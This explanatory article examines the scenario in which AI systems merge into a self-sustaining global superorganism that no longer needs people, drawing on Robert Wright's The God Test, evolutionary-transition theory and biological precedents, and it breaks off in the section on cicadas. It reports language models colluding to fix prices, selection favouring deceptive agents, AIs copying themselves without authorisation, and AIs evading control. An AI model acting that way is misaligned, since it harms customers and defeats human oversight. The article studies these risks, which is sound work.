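# The scenario in which AI forms a global superorganism that no longer needs people

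## What the scenario says and where it comes from

The global AI superorganism is a scenario for the long-run future in which advanced AI systems link up until they behave as one worldwide system, that system learns to keep itself running, and people end up with no role in it. A superorganism is a group of organisms or machines so interdependent that it acts as a single living thing. The usual example is an ant colony. It builds, feeds and defends itself although no single ant understands the whole, and its workers leave breeding to a queen. Writers who apply the idea to the planet often speak of a global brain, meaning the worldwide network of people and machines viewed as one system that processes information and acts on it.

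The scenario draws on the biological idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, cells that once lived alone became parts of bodies, and some insects became parts of colonies. People who find the scenario plausible tend to see AI as the next such transition. They also worry, for reasons unrelated to biology, that machines able to do everything people do would not need people.

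### The four steps

As an argument, the scenario runs like this:

1. Trend: life forms ever larger wholes, and AI continues this.
2. Cohesion: AI systems combine into one system.
3. Self-sufficiency: that system runs without human work.
4. Displacement: it gives people no role, or does not keep them.

The trend is evidence about AI only if whatever pushed cells to combine into bodies also acts on machines, which neither breed nor starve in the ordinary sense. If it does, the trend gives a reason to expect a merger of AI systems that no one has yet observed. The scenario's other steps could still follow without the trend, for example if AI systems merged for purely commercial reasons.

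A network can connect most of the world, as the telephone network did, without becoming a single organism with its own goals. The superorganism in this scenario would be made up of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue a goal, rather than only answering questions. One example is a program that writes software, tests it and fixes what fails. Millions of agents could exchange messages while working for rival owners, much as firms do now. To count as one system, they would have to share goals or depend on one another so heavily that their separate goals stopped mattering.

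Self-sufficiency is the ability of a machine system to power, repair, reproduce and improve itself without human work. It depends on mines, power stations, chip factories and repair crews at least as much as on software. A system that could out-think every human engineer could still lose power because nobody replaced a transformer.

Displacement combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people no longer do anything better or more cheaply than machines. The second is that the system has no reason to look after people it does not need. This second claim depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. An aligned system could keep people in comfort even if they did no work, because their welfare would be one of its aims. A badly aligned one might get rid of people who were still somewhat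 useful if they interfered with a higher-priority goal.

The full scenario requires cohesion, self-sufficiency and displacement together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of the three. Some of these could happen without the others. Separate, competing AI systems could leave people without work or influence even if they never formed a global brain, and a global brain could form but still need people for centuries.

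### What could become of people

"Humans become obsolete" can mean several things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. People might be working parts of the superorganism, less independent than before but necessary to it. They might be kept without a function, like pets or animals in a reserve. Or they might die out, either quickly or by slow decline.

People who are working parts of the superorganism differ from people it keeps as pets mostly in their leverage. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, retells the story of Menenius Agrippa, a Roman consul who calmed the rebellious plebeians by comparing the state to a body. Agrippa told them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the entire body would perish. He was arguing for obedience, but the comparison supports bargaining just as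 well, since a body that needs its hands has to feed them. People without a function would have no such leverage. Their position would depend on the system's goals, or on rules that the system kept following after it could safely ignore them.

Once AI no longer needs people, they could be kept alive or they could disappear. If AI could run the economy alone, people would lose their bargaining power. Whether they would also lose their lives, or even their comfort, depends on alignment and on who controls the machines.

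### Older versions, in which people are the parts

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early and largely complete version of the scenario. It describes a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and gives the reasons in a treatise by one of the country's scholars. The scholar argues that machines are developing far faster than animals ever did. Machines can't breed without human help, but red clover can't breed without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no means of reproduction. People build, fuel and mend the machines, and this work governs more and more of their lives. The treatise also considers the reply that people's happiness is safe as long as they remain useful to the machines, which the scholar rejects as degrading. In the modern scenario, that reply no longer applies because people stop being useful.

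Herbert Spencer, a British philosopher and one of the founders of sociology, systematically compared societies to organisms in *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896). Spencer argued that a society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, has parts that increasingly depend on one another, and outlives those parts. But Spencer thought the likeness broke down at the mind. In a higher animal, "consciousness is concentrated in a small part of the aggregate" (quoted by Heylighen), while in a society it is spread through all the members. A network of AIs that did most of the world's thinking would be close to the concentrated organ that Spencer found missing, and people would be like the tissue that a brain directs.

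Thomas Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, credits the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler with popularising the word "superorganism", beginning with a 1919 speech in the form of letters from a termite king. Wheeler recognised that worker ants living in colonies had lost their wings, their fertility and the organs that let their ancestors survive alone, and that their brains and sense organs had shrunk. He and others were horrified by the thought that humanity might be drifting the same way. However, the colony still needs these diminished workers, because it would starve without them.

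Writers of fiction applied the idea to people at about the same time, and Moynihan has recovered several forgotten examples. In Gaston de Pawlowski's 1912 novel, a planetary organism forms unnoticed out of global trade. It has no consciousness, yet people who once made machines for their own ends now exist to feed them. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that outgrows the desert and does all the world's thinking, while people come to function in unison as its neurons. Britton, a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, thought this a splendid prospect. The philosopher Bertrand Russell admired Britton but pointed out that a brain governs its body as an autocrat. He asked whether there was any reason to suppose that hair and nails like being cut, his point being that a larger organism need not treat its parts well.

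Paul Gurk's *Tuzub-37*, written in Berlin under the Nazis, comes closest to this scenario. In it, a merged and regimented humanity flattens the Earth's surface, replaces flesh with metal and works towards the "procreation of machines by machines", a self-sufficiency that will make people unnecessary.

The scenario's best-known ancestor, the noosphere, is far more optimistic. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, began writing in the 1920s about this layer of thought around the Earth, made of linked human minds. Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, an essay from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter, describes Teilhard's idea as a "brain of brains" in which individual humans were the neurons and radio and television connected them. In 1947 Teilhard praised computers for sparing people tedious work and speeding up thought, which makes them aids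 to the neurons rather than neurons themselves. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, the other leading proponent of the noosphere, paid more attention to what thinking beings were doing to the planet's surface. Both men expected the noosphere's development to unite humankind and end well. Vernadsky held, even in the middle of the Second World War, that no accident of human history could stop it.

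Heylighen gave the idea its modern technical form. He defines the global brain as the intelligent network that people form together with their computers, databases and communication links. It makes decisions and solves problems, and no person, organisation or machine controls it. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* explains part of the mechanism through stigmergy, the unplanned cooperation that arises when agents change a shared environment and others respond to the changes. For example, one person edits an encyclopedia article, a stranger improves the edit, and a decent article results without anyone directing the work. Web links work in a similar way, since each new link helps search engines rank pages for everybody else. Heylighen expected swarms of software agents to follow these links too, learning what their users wanted. He thought that such feedback could bring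 about a transition comparable to the origin of multicellular life, perhaps around 2040, and that the resulting superorganism would include "the whole of humanity" and its technology.

A companion article, *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007), describes global society as a network of components that produce one another, and therefore as a living system. On this view, society already sustains itself, but people are among the components that sustain it. In the scenario, the network continues to produce itself without people.

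### AIs as neurons: *The God Test*

When computers only stored and carried messages, a global brain needed people to write the messages and decide what to do about them. AI agents can now do both, so one can imagine a global brain in which they replace people as the nodes.

Robert Wright's work shows the change from a superorganism made of people to one that also includes AIs. In an earlier comment on the internet, quoted in Big Think's *Becoming One With the Internet*, he said it was not outlandish to think of people as "neurons in a giant superorganism". In *The God Test* (Wright, 2026), he asks readers to take seriously a future with something increasingly like a global brain, whose neurons "increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs". The book, published in June 2026, is the fullest recent statement of this view of AI.

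Wright argues that AI marks a threshold in the history of life, not only of technology. He holds that biological and cultural evolution tend towards larger and more complex organisation, and that AI is arriving just as a worldwide community takes shape. He combines two predictions that had been made separately, Teilhard's of a worldwide community and that of artificial minds by the scientists who in 1955 proposed the founding AI workshop at Dartmouth College. AI makes a global brain easier to build and, in Wright's view, more necessary, because he sees no realistic alternative that would protect human interests. It also makes the project more dangerous, since a brain that depends on AI can go wrong in ways that Teilhard's could not.

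The book also explains why AI fits so readily into Teilhard's picture. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from a vast amount of human writing. The Nonzero essay compares its answer to a question about a historical event with the result of a vote among everyone whose writing on the event was in the training text. Each model is therefore a brain of brains, and a noosphere full of them becomes a "brain of brains of brains", a phrase that Undark's *Book Review* highlights. This gives people a place in the system even where no living person takes part, but the place is not secure. A network that had absorbed humanity's writing might carry on without the writers, just as a library remains useful after the people who wrote its books have died.

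According to a passage from the book in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, "There's going to be a global brain in the end", but it is still open whether people build it gradually and cooperatively or it "gets hastily assembled amid crisis or chaos". Wright likens the first to building oneself a home and the second to stumbling into a prison. The show's notes connect this choice with the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single top-level decision-making order for the world, whether democratic, despotic or run by machines. For Wright, the easy way to a singleton is deliberate, decentralised coordination between countries, and the hard way is a coup or some other seizure of power. Even the hard way leaves people inside the system, as the prison comparison implies.

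Some reviewers put the thesis more strongly than Wright does. The New Republic's reviewer describes his AI as "a great, superseding mind", which suggests a successor to humanity. Wright's own phrase in the opening pages on the noosphere is "hybrid planetary mind", and he wants people to get the relationship between the two kinds of neuron right. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a blogger's review of the book, makes a more technical complaint. Wright describes the training of a language model as a kind of natural selection that compresses long stretches of human evolution into a few months. The reviewer objects that training involves no population of variants from which the fittest survive. Instead, the software calculates which direction of change will reduce the model's errors and adjusts the model that way. The reviewer is right about the mechanism. But Wright also makes a separate evolutionary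 claim, about which models customers and companies choose, that does not depend on the first. Buyers may well prefer an agent that conceals their weak bargaining position, and so favour a talent for deception that no alignment researcher wanted. The reviewer grants that tuning models to please users could come to resemble the breeding of domestic animals, but thinks it is too early for much of that to have happened.

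The version in which AI needs nobody appears in Wright's first chapter as a worry of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Hinton worries that AI might grow capable enough to sustain itself without human help, "at which point it might decide it had no use for human beings". He also remarked that people may have worked out how to build immortal beings, though the immortality is "not for us". Wright reports this prospect but does not forecast it. The four-step scenario combines Hinton's self-sustaining machine with Wright's planetary brain, a combination Wright does not make himself.

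In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked Wright for his probability of doom. Wright used to dismiss the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He still does not share Yudkowsky's confidence, but he can no longer find a way to refute the basic concern. He put the chance of total human extinction within 100 years at "closer to 5% than 0", and a little higher for 200 years. He also raised a broader danger, a catastrophe unprecedented in the share of humanity killed or suffering and in how long the suffering lasts. He wished he could put the chance of that within a century below 50% but was not sure he could. Shapira then proposed a looser test of doom than extinction, a world without modern humans living decent lives, and Wright put the chance of that at 4 or 5%.

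These figures come from a conversation, and they do not quite fit together. The looser test covers every case of extinction and many others, so its probability should be clearly higher than the one given for extinction. The figures also don't measure the odds of the superorganism, because a war or an engineered disease could end the species without any self-sustaining network, and a network could make everyone superfluous without killing anyone. The gap between 5% and 50% has more to do with a nearer danger, which Wright discusses for much of the interview. He thinks it disturbingly likely that life will be dystopian within about eight years, because rapid progress in AI will disrupt work, education and family life all at once, and frightened societies tend to accept authoritarian rulers, who would find AI very useful.

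## The claim that evolution leads to ever larger wholes

The trend, the first step of the argument, rests on an established theory in biology. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published it in 1995, in a book and a paper about changes in how living things store and pass on information. Many of these changes also joined things that had reproduced separately into a larger unit. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* and *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* between them give the full list of eight:

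1. Replicating molecules gathered inside primitive cells.
2. Independent genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over from RNA as the store of genetic information.
4. Simple cells like bacteria gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus.
5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual organisms.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies.
8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

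Critics complained that this list mixed different kinds of event. DNA's takeover from RNA, for example, changed how life stored information without merging any organisms. Human societies are also a doubtful case because, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) notes, the people in them have not fused into a higher-level individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes changes in how information is stored from those that also create a new unit for natural selection to act on. Biologists call the second kind transitions in individuality, and only these produce larger wholes in the sense the scenario requires. Szathmáry later cut the list to seven, but according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, it still ends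 with human societies and language.

### How separate organisms become one

Organisms that merge must first gain something by staying together. Cells, for example, can form a clump too big for a predator to swallow. Something must also stop them exploiting one another. A cell that took its share of the food and spent all its energy on dividing would leave more descendants than its neighbours until the body died, which is roughly what happens in cancer. Once the parts can reproduce only through the whole, natural selection acts on differences between whole bodies. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) describes this as fitness moving up to the higher level.

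*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) lists three mechanisms that limit conflict among the parts of a larger whole. One is a bottleneck, such as the single fertilised egg from which an animal grows. Because they all come from that egg, the animal's cells have nearly identical genes and little basis for conflict. Another is policing, as when worker bees destroy eggs that other workers have laid. The last is a division of labour in reproduction. A liver cell cannot produce a new animal, so it can pass on its genes only by helping the egg or sperm cells that can.

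Relatedness explains why some mergers are easier than others. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s that a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Cells in a clone have *r* = 1, so a gene for giving up one offspring spreads if the recipient gains more than one. Full siblings in a sexual family have *r* = ½, so the recipient must gain more than two. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that conflict was absent when many-celled bodies first evolved but present at the origin of insect colonies, where relatives could disagree about who should replace the founding queen.

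Some mergers unite unrelated partners. Complex cells, for example, came from the union of two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that such partners have to align their reproductive interests and develop a joint system of heredity, which clones have from the start.

### From bands to a global community

Wright extends the pattern into human history, arguing that once people appeared, cultural evolution drove much of the movement towards larger wholes. By cultural evolution he means change in everything people pass on other than through their genes, including technologies, religions and ideologies. In his account, it led people from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms and states, and has now brought them to the verge of a global community. According to Scialabba's (2026) review for UnHerd, Wright argued in *Nonzero* (1999)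 that growing complexity favours cooperative strategies.

The theory relies on non-zero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. For example, two villages could dig a canal that waters both their fields. Each village that digs spends 3 units of labour and adds 4 units to the harvest, which the villages share equally.

| | Village B digs | Village B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Village A digs** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
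| **Village A shirks** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The villages can gain 2 units together, but each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, so nobody digs. If a chief fines shirkers 2 units, a village that shirks gets 0 when its neighbour digs and −2 when its neighbour shirks. Digging is then the better choice in both cases, and each village ends up with 1. Policing plays roughly the same role in a bee colony.

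The chief could also tax away nine-tenths of each village's gain from the canal and still leave both slightly better off than without it. Joint gains can explain why a larger whole forms, but they don't determine who benefits. They can also come at the expense of outsiders. In an experiment that Wright described on The Cognitive Revolution, researchers told two language models to sell widgets and maximise revenue, and let them talk to each other. The models cooperated to fix prices, which harmed their customers.

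The comparison between states and bodies fails for reproduction, because citizens still have children of their own and states do not ordinarily have offspring that inherit their features. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025) finds a closer parallel in partnerships between unrelated organisms, because people who specialise come to depend on one another irreversibly without being close kin. This similarity is real, but it means Wright's line from cells to civilisation is measured by reproduction in the first half and by interdependence in the second.

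### Does life tend towards complexity?

The New Republic's reviewer calls Wright's upward path "mostly hokum" because worms, algae and bacteria are still around, many simple creatures evolved quite recently, and many complex ones have died out. This is a good argument against the view that evolution discards simpler forms, but the theory of major transitions doesn't claim that it does. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler and more complex forms coexist after a transition. If anything, the survival of bacteria weakens the case for the scenario's last step. Bacteria have flourished alongside complex cells for more than a billion years, so the evolutionary record gives no general reason to expect a new whole to eliminate everything outside it.

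Lineages can also become simpler. Finite Ape's reviewer mentions that cats' brains shrank under domestication, and suggests that greater complexity is an advantage mainly in stable, predictable surroundings. Cats are still many-celled animals, so they have not dropped a level of organisation, but brewer's yeast, a single-celled fungus with many-celled ancestors, has. Transmissible cancers, which Rainey discusses, are former parts of animals that have gone back to reproducing for themselves. One such tumour began in the cells of a dog and now passes between dogs as a separate evolving lineage, and others live in Tasmanian devils and shellfish.

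The most complex forms can become more complex over time without anything pushing them in that direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this in *Full House* (1996) with a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers at random between its wall and the gutter. He cannot walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, even though his steps don't favour that direction. Life began near a similar wall, a lower limit on complexity, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently.

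A small calculation shows the effect. Sixteen lineages start at level one, the lowest level of complexity. In each period, half the lineages at every level move up one level and half move down one, except that those at level one stay there if they can't move up. After four periods, six lineages are at level one, four at level two, four at level three, and one each at levels four and five. The maximum has risen from one to five and the average has more than doubled, but level one still has the most lineages.

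The biologist Daniel McShea called this a passive trend. In a driven trend, by contrast, increases are more common than decreases. One test is whether the minimum has risen, as it should in a strongly driven trend. The continued abundance of bacteria shows that it has not. Another test is to follow lineages that start well above the lower limit and count how often they move in each direction. This is hard to do for the major transitions because there are so few of them.

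Wright replies that evolution can have a direction, as he claims it does, without a purpose or mysterious force. His main evidence, which he gave on The Cognitive Revolution, is that multicellular life evolved independently a number of times, as did wings and eyes, which suggests a strong evolutionary impetus. He also points to arms races, including those within a species, which he thinks made humans better at deceiving, arguing and pursuing power. Such arms races could supply the upward push that a driven trend requires.

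Multicellular life evolved repeatedly, which is good evidence that it was no fluke. This does not show that the trend was driven, because random change in enough lineages would also produce multicellular life many times. The evidence also covers only some of the steps to larger wholes. The complex cells that make up every animal and plant seem to have arisen just once, and only one species has built states. The whole progression to a global brain, which Wright's book allows readers to think of as "very, very likely", cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

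Natural selection also cannot explain the final stage, global unity. Bodies became well integrated partly because badly integrated ones kept losing to them, but Earth has only one global society, with no rivals and no offspring. Wright mentions the physicist Lee Smolin's speculation about selection among universes, but he does so when discussing whether evolution has a purpose. He argues that shared danger should unite people, because AI gives everyone a common interest in controlling it. This would depend on foresight, which often fails. The New Republic's reviewer observes that the threat of nuclear war has lasted 80 years without making humanity wiser or more cooperative. This is a little harsh, given the arms-control treaties, but the threat has not produced a global community.

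### Training as evolution

To Wright, "evolution" seems at least as good a word as "learning" for the training of a language model. He says people's command of language has two sources. Natural selection gave the brain some way of representing meaning, and each child then learns a particular language. A language model gets both from training. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, connected this with the question of why models need so much more text than children do. Perhaps children need less because evolution has already given them part of what a model has to get from training.

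This compares what evolution and training achieve. Wright's book also compares how they work, describing training as "prediction, mutation, prediction, mutation". Finite Ape's reviewer rejects this second comparison. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes how training uses a method called gradient descent to change the weights gradually and reduce the model's error.

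A model with a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)² has an error of 4 at *w* = 1, where the slope is −4. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, so a step size of 0.1 takes the weight from 1 to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. Lowering the error by natural selection would require making many copies with random changes, discarding the worse ones and breeding from the rest. The reviewer compares Wright's account to Lamarck's discredited theory, in which a giraffe acquires a long neck by reaching for high branches.

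*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) supports the critic from an engineering standpoint. It argues that AI routinely uses forms of selection but lacks heritable variation, because many models are monolithic systems that cannot generate it. Engineers can add this variation by mutating a population of models, but ordinary training doesn't include that step.

Even if training were natural selection in the strictest sense, that would do little to support the trend Wright describes toward larger wholes. Training improves one model, much as natural selection can improve an eye. It does not join things that reproduced separately into something that reproduces as a whole, as happened when single cells evolved into bodies.

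### Selection among models

Wright separately describes competition between finished models, which is closer to real evolution because developers build on the models customers choose. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development would meet all three and would therefore favour selfish, power-seeking systems.

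In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders made many dogs meek by seldom letting aggressive ones reproduce. The deciding factor is who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which models to develop, release and discard. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival lineages and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes AI a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. However, Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality.

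Szathmáry is more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They fear that the first could turn into the second. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that do not affect human control. AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, which might help a system escape. Any imperfect control on copying would also favour the systems best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

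Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. The example is less reassuring than he suggests, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent can act on the computers it runs on. He argues more convincingly that many customers with different tastes are still breeders, just as thousands of separate farmers were, and that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction.

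In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but it would make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides differ mainly over how close the danger is.

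Human control could also weaken even if no AI escapes it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a future in which people still decide which AI systems get computing power, but the systems design their own successors.

### Would AI form a new individual?

Uncontrolled evolution among AIs would produce lineages that compete for computing power and electricity, which seems closer to a population of bacteria than to a single organism. Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". But one population replacing another is ordinary extinction, and would count as a major transition only in the looser sense of a new way to store and transmit information. A transition in the strict sense would require AIs that once copied themselves separately to become able to reproduce only together.

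Rainey considers how AI might become part of a new individual that, in every version, includes people. Today's language models do not qualify because they persist without having offspring, although developers retrain them and keep the improvements. They could still influence which people thrive, and so push human evolution in a new direction. A new individual could arise if AIs began to reproduce and evolve on their own and then formed lasting partnerships with people, as the ancestors of complex cells did with one another. It could also arise if children inherited AI systems shaped by their parents' use, so that each pairing of person and AI had descendants.

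Rainey sees a similar possibility in business. Firms compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines and knowledge were in a portable AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and recruit people around it, creating a daughter firm that resembled the parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that reproduced most reliably, and firms would probably keep the workers who went along with the AI's decisions. Rainey acknowledges that the idea is speculative. People might be only components of such a whole, as mitochondria are of a cell. An evolutionary individual would also not necessarily be a global brain. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation it would need to be a single mind.

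If AIs merged only with one another, people would be in the position of the bacteria that lived alongside the first animals. Some of those bacteria ended up in animals' guts, some caused disease, and most carried on as before. The theory of transitions explains how parts form a whole, so it is little help in predicting how that whole will treat organisms that never joined.

### What a past trend can predict

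So few transitions are weak evidence about the next one, and they give almost no guidance on its timing, since some were hundreds of millions of years apart. It is also hard for people to judge how likely the sequence was. Any creature able to ask must belong to a lineage that went through every step, so it will find the full sequence in its past whether such sequences are common in the universe or extremely rare.

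The mechanism is a better guide than the trend, because we can check whether its conditions hold for AI. Separate units tend to merge when they benefit from merging and something suppresses conflict among them, and they become one individual when they can reproduce only together. For AI, the questions are whether agents achieve more together, what stops them from working against each other, and who decides which of them get copied. At present, rival companies make most of these decisions, and each has its own models to promote.

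## What happened to the parts in earlier evolutionary transitions

If people became parts of a larger whole, the nearest precedents would be the bacteria, cells and insects that have done so. Most of these parts still exist, though they can do far less than their free-living ancestors. In a few lineages, the whole acquired a substitute for one of its parts, and the part disappeared.

### Mitochondria and their missing genes

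Mitochondria, which release most of the energy that complex cells use, descend from the bacterium that joined with an archaeon to form the first such cell. As it evolved into a mitochondrion, the bacterium lost between 1,000 and 3,000 genes, some of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, and only 13 code for proteins. According to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*, the surrounding cell now makes more than 95% of mitochondrial proteins, which the mitochondria import.

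Genes moved mostly from the mitochondrion to the nucleus. Fragments of DNA from a damaged mitochondrion sometimes end up in the nucleus. If the nuclear copy of a gene works, the mitochondrial copy can decay without harming the cell. Once it does, the mitochondrion depends on the nucleus for that protein. After enough genes have moved this way, the mitochondrion can no longer live outside a cell.

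But nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria too. Cyanide kills people within minutes by stopping their mitochondria from using oxygen. This mutual dependence has lasted more than a billion years, although mitochondria cannot bargain. Cells that failed to maintain their mitochondria usually died, so the cells alive today mostly descend from ones that succeeded.

A part that has lost nearly all its independence can still work against the whole, as some mitochondria do. In many flowering plants, mitochondria reach the next generation through seeds but not pollen, and some carry genes that prevent the plant from making pollen. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved in response.

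### Yeast cells that joined in the laboratory

Biologists have watched single cells become parts of simple bodies in experiments with yeast, the first of which William Ratcliff and colleagues described in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012). They grew ten populations of single-celled brewer's yeast in liquid. Each day they let the yeast settle briefly and moved only what had sunk to the bottom into fresh liquid. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that stuck together. Within 60 days, branching, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations.

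The clusters form because new cells stay attached to the cells that produced them, so the cells in a cluster are near-identical copies of one another. When a cluster grows large enough, it breaks into pieces that grow and break in turn. Clusters from late in the experiment also contained more cells that had died through programmed cell death. Ratcliff's team argued that dead cells act as breaking points, which let a cluster release more offspring. If so, some cells were dying for the benefit of the cluster after only two months.

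In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, putting snowflake yeast through 600 daily rounds of selection, or about 3,000 generations. Their 15 populations differed in whether and how they used oxygen. The five that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than the original ones. These clusters were also roughly 10,000 times tougher, because their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled. The populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic.

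The early stages of this process are easy to reverse. Early snowflake yeast forms clusters because one gene, *ACE2*, no longer works, and biologists can turn it back into single cells by restoring that gene. No such simple repair would let a liver cell or a mitochondrion live alone. The experiments suggest that joining can be quick and that the loss of independence comes later, as each part adapts to the constant presence of the others. They can't show how unrelated partners would behave, because the yeast cells were clones. The researchers also imposed the pressure to grow large.

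### Why parts grow simpler

Insect workers show the same reduction in whole animals. Wheeler noticed it in ants a century ago, and in some species it is extreme. Fire ant workers, for example, have no ovaries.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues describe simplification as a repeated effect of major transitions and offer two explanations. The first is that a specialised part wastes resources if it keeps its general abilities. The second is that those abilities can threaten the whole, as when cells multiply and cause cancer or worker insects lay their own eggs. They write that "intelligent units may be more useful, but simpler units are more easily controlled". They see a milder version of the trend in social mammals. In groups of closer relatives, division of labour increases, while aggression, coalition-building and brain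 size decline.

Moynihan gives the example of naked mole rats, which live in colonies with a division of labour and have tiny brains for rodents of their size. He wonders whether people are drifting the same way, because human brains seem to be smaller than those of our ancestors. This is weak evidence, because researchers dispute the size and timing of the decline, and smaller bodies could explain some of it.

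Human societies are the main exception to the pattern. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that people move freely between overlapping groups and have not formed separate superorganisms. Language lets a society coordinate clever, self-interested people through reputation, payment, stories and punishment, without first making them simple. Cooperation on a very large scale evidently does not require unintelligent parts. However, societies have never had anything cleverer than people to rely on. A society that could get general intelligence from machines would have less reason to cultivate it in its members.

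### A cell that lost its mitochondria

*A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues, 2016) reported the first known complex cell with no mitochondria, not even a shrunken remnant of them. Biologists had long thought that every complex cell needed one or the other. The exception is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a group whose known members all live inside animals.

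Researchers sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, found 16,629 genes that code for proteins, and searched these for signs of a mitochondrion. They looked for the machinery that imports proteins into mitochondria, the proteins that carry molecules across the mitochondrial membrane, and the signals that direct proteins there. None of the searches found a credible set. To test their methods, they ran one of the searches on organisms with very reduced mitochondria, and it found at least a few characteristic proteins each time. They also searched *Monocercomonoides* for the proteins of the Golgi body, another cell structure that nobody had seen in it under a microscope, and found many.

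The loss seems to have happened in stages. The organism's distant ancestors moved into places with little oxygen, where mitochondria could no longer use it to release energy from food. The cells got their energy by other means, and their mitochondria shrank but did not vanish, because mitochondria also help to build iron-sulphur clusters, small chemical components that many proteins need. The gut parasite *Giardia* is still at this stage. It makes all its energy elsewhere in the cell but keeps a remnant of the mitochondrion.

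An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* then picked up bacterial genes for building iron-sulphur clusters outside the mitochondrion. Its closest sequenced relative, *Paratrimastix*, has both these genes and a mitochondrial remnant, so Karnkowska and colleagues think the lineage gained the substitute before it lost the mitochondrion. They concede that they could have missed a mitochondrion with entirely different proteins, though nobody could recognise it as one.

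The mitochondrion survived losing its main function because it had another that nothing else could perform, and it disappeared only after something else could. The job that keeps a part in place may therefore be an obscure one that is hard to replace, whereas people who expect to be needed often point to what they are best at. In *Paratrimastix*, a remnant persisted even after a substitute arrived. Little was known about what that remnant does, so it might have some further use.

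### Cicadas that changed partners

Cicadas feed on plant sap, which lacks many nutrients, and they depend on bacteria inside their bodies to make what is missing. Mothers pass these bacteria on through their eggs. One bacterium, *Sulcia*, makes most of the amino acids a cicada can't make for itself. Its lineage has lived in insects for up to 260 million years. In many cicadas a second bacterium, *Hodgkinia*, supplies two more amino acids, histidine and methionine, and two vitamins.

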